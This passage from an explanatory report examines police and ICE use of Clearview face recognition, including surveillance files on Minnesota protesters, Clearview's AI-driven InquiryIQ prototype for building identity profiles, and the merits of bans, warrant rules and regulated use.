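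The filings therefore confirm that federal agents used Clearview to add to a file on a named protester, but they don't show how often agents did this. Riach has received only two Clearview search results and wants the court to order the release of the rest. The judge refused to postpone the 27 August hearing on his request, according to States Newsroom's *New court filings reveal more details of undercover agents’ surveillance* (2026). Most of what HSI collected came from undercover agents, licence plates and subpoenas. The ACLU of Minnesota says the agency kept dossiers on people and organisations it had no legitimate reason to suspect of federal crimes.

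The department has repeatedly denied keeping a database of protesters. The question arose after a woman filmed an ICE agent in January telling her that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist (Mother Jones, 2026). The agent may have been trying to frighten her. The denial and the Minnesota filings can both be accurate if agents keep information on protesters in ordinary case files, though the difference may matter little to the people in those files.

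The federal law closest to this problem is the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless the records are relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. An agency that opens an investigation into a protest movement can claim this exception for almost everything it collects. EPIC's *Privacy Rights Advocates Challenge Trump-Vance Administration’s Secret Tracking of People* (July 2026) announced a lawsuit by the group and three individuals, who allege that the department has a secret policy of collecting and keeping information on people who peacefully observe immigration enforcement.

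### The InquiryIQ prototype

Agents in Minnesota had to piece together their files from several kinds of work. In September 2026 WIRED reported that Clearview had built a prototype, InquiryIQ, that would automate much of the online research. According to *Оруэлл о таком даже не подозревал* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the report, the evidence came from Clearview's login page, which sent thousands of lines of code to visitors' browsers before they logged in. The code included instructions, warnings and descriptions of features. It showed what the tool was meant to do but not how well it worked, because it did not include the part that ran on Clearview's servers.

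An investigator would start with an ordinary face search and choose which results to pursue. They could add details such as age, race and eye colour. An AI model would then search the web, open pages and run face recognition on the photos it found. It would gather the results into a "Candidate Graph", a map of possible identities and connections, with likely addresses, phone numbers, employers, social media accounts, aliases, arrests and associates.

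Clearview's chief executive, Amos Kyler, said that no police user had tried InquiryIQ, a prototype. It offered models from xAI and Amazon's Bedrock service, which Kyler said were included so that developers could compare them. The company had no plans to release the tool in its current form. The tool's code included a warning that accounts, arrest records and demographic details might be wrong, and investigators had to confirm that they had independently checked a finding before adding it to a profile. Clearview calls the tool an "analyst assistant", according to Gulf News' *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

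Each automatic step could add an error. If the software linked one item to the next correctly nine times out of ten, a chain of five links would be entirely correct only about 59 per cent of the time. If the first face match is wrong, everything after it may be accurate information about the wrong person. A long profile with an address, a job and friends is more persuasive than a single lookalike photo, even when all of it depends on that photo. The confirmation step would help only if investigators did the checking, and the Evansville officer got past a similar check by filling in the box.

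For protesters, the main change would be that police could research each of them in much less time. If an analyst needs a day to research one person by hand, 500 faces from a march would take about two working years, so police have to choose whom to look into. At ten minutes each, software would finish in about 83 hours, or sooner if it researched several people at once, and nobody would have to decide that a particular marcher was worth the effort.

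Reporters would have more to fear from the list of associates. When Ton-That searched for Hill's face, one result showed her beside a person she had been interviewing, but someone still had to notice and identify that person. InquiryIQ would run face recognition on the photos it found, so it could do this itself and add a confidential source to a map of the reporter's contacts. An investigator wouldn't need to suspect the source or even know that the reporter had one.

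Clearview argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how investigators found their information. A log of every query and page visited would help a defence lawyer trace a mistake, which is nearly impossible when a detective has searched Google by hand. But if Clearview held the log, it would know much more about each inquiry than it does from a probe photo. In 2019 it could learn from a face alert that an officer had searched for Hill. A record of an InquiryIQ session could also show which of her contacts the officer had looked into. If the AI model ran on another company's servers, that company might receive some of this information.

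### Ban, warrant or regulated use

Supporters of a ban can point to how often police have got round narrower rules. A ban is also easier to enforce, because an invoice or a login is enough to prove a breach, while proving that a search was improper usually takes a case file. Of the three approaches, only a ban addresses the ACLU of Minnesota's objection that adopting face recognition at all lets the government watch whole communities without warrants.

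The strongest objection to a complete ban on police face recognition is the Las Vegas child-abuse case, in which investigators had run out of other ways to find the man. Vermont restricts the technology but makes an exception for child sexual exploitation cases. Opponents of exceptions can cite ICE, which bought its first Clearview accounts in 2019 for its child exploitation unit. By 2026 its investigative arm, HSI, was searching for a protester. This shows that exceptions can grow when an agency sets its own, but it is weaker evidence against an exception written into a statute, which only a legislature can widen.

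A warrant rule would leave the decision to a judge. Police would have to explain which crime they were investigating and why identifying the person in the photo would help. They could still identify an abused child, because a search warrant depends on a likely connection to evidence, not on suspicion of the person in the picture. Emergencies could be an exception, as they are for searches of homes.

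Warrants would do much less to prevent wrongful arrests. Police who have a picture of someone committing a crime can easily meet the standard for a warrant, and the judge who approves the search cannot know whether its result will be right. Clearview can identify a stranger from a face, whereas a search by name needs a name. This is a reason to require a warrant for Clearview even if police object that they can look for the same public photos on Google.

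Defenders of regulated use would let police search without a judge's approval but control what happens before and after the search through training, case numbers, audits, corroboration and disclosure. Unlike a warrant, some of these rules address the point at which a false match harms someone. Miami's policy shows that they can at least produce records that outsiders can check. But the agency usually enforces the rules against itself and can change them, as the withdrawal of the 2023 federal directive shows.

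The table applies the three approaches to four searches described earlier, assuming that officers obeyed the rules.

| Search | Ban | Warrant rule | Regulated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect in the Las Vegas abuse case | Prevents it | Allows it | Allows it |
| The fake ID that led to Angela Lipps | Prevents it | Probably allows it | Allows it, but requires real corroboration before an arrest |
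| Isaac Sant's selfie | Prevents it | Agents must show a judge a link to a crime | Depends on whether the agency considers the protest protected |
| Hill's photo, uploaded as a demonstration | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it if someone checks the case number |

A legislature can combine several approaches. Maine nearly bans the use of outside vendors, requires probable cause, limits searches to serious crimes and provides that a match alone does not justify an arrest. It also makes records of the requests public, with personal details removed. But an ICE agent working in Maine can still use Clearview.
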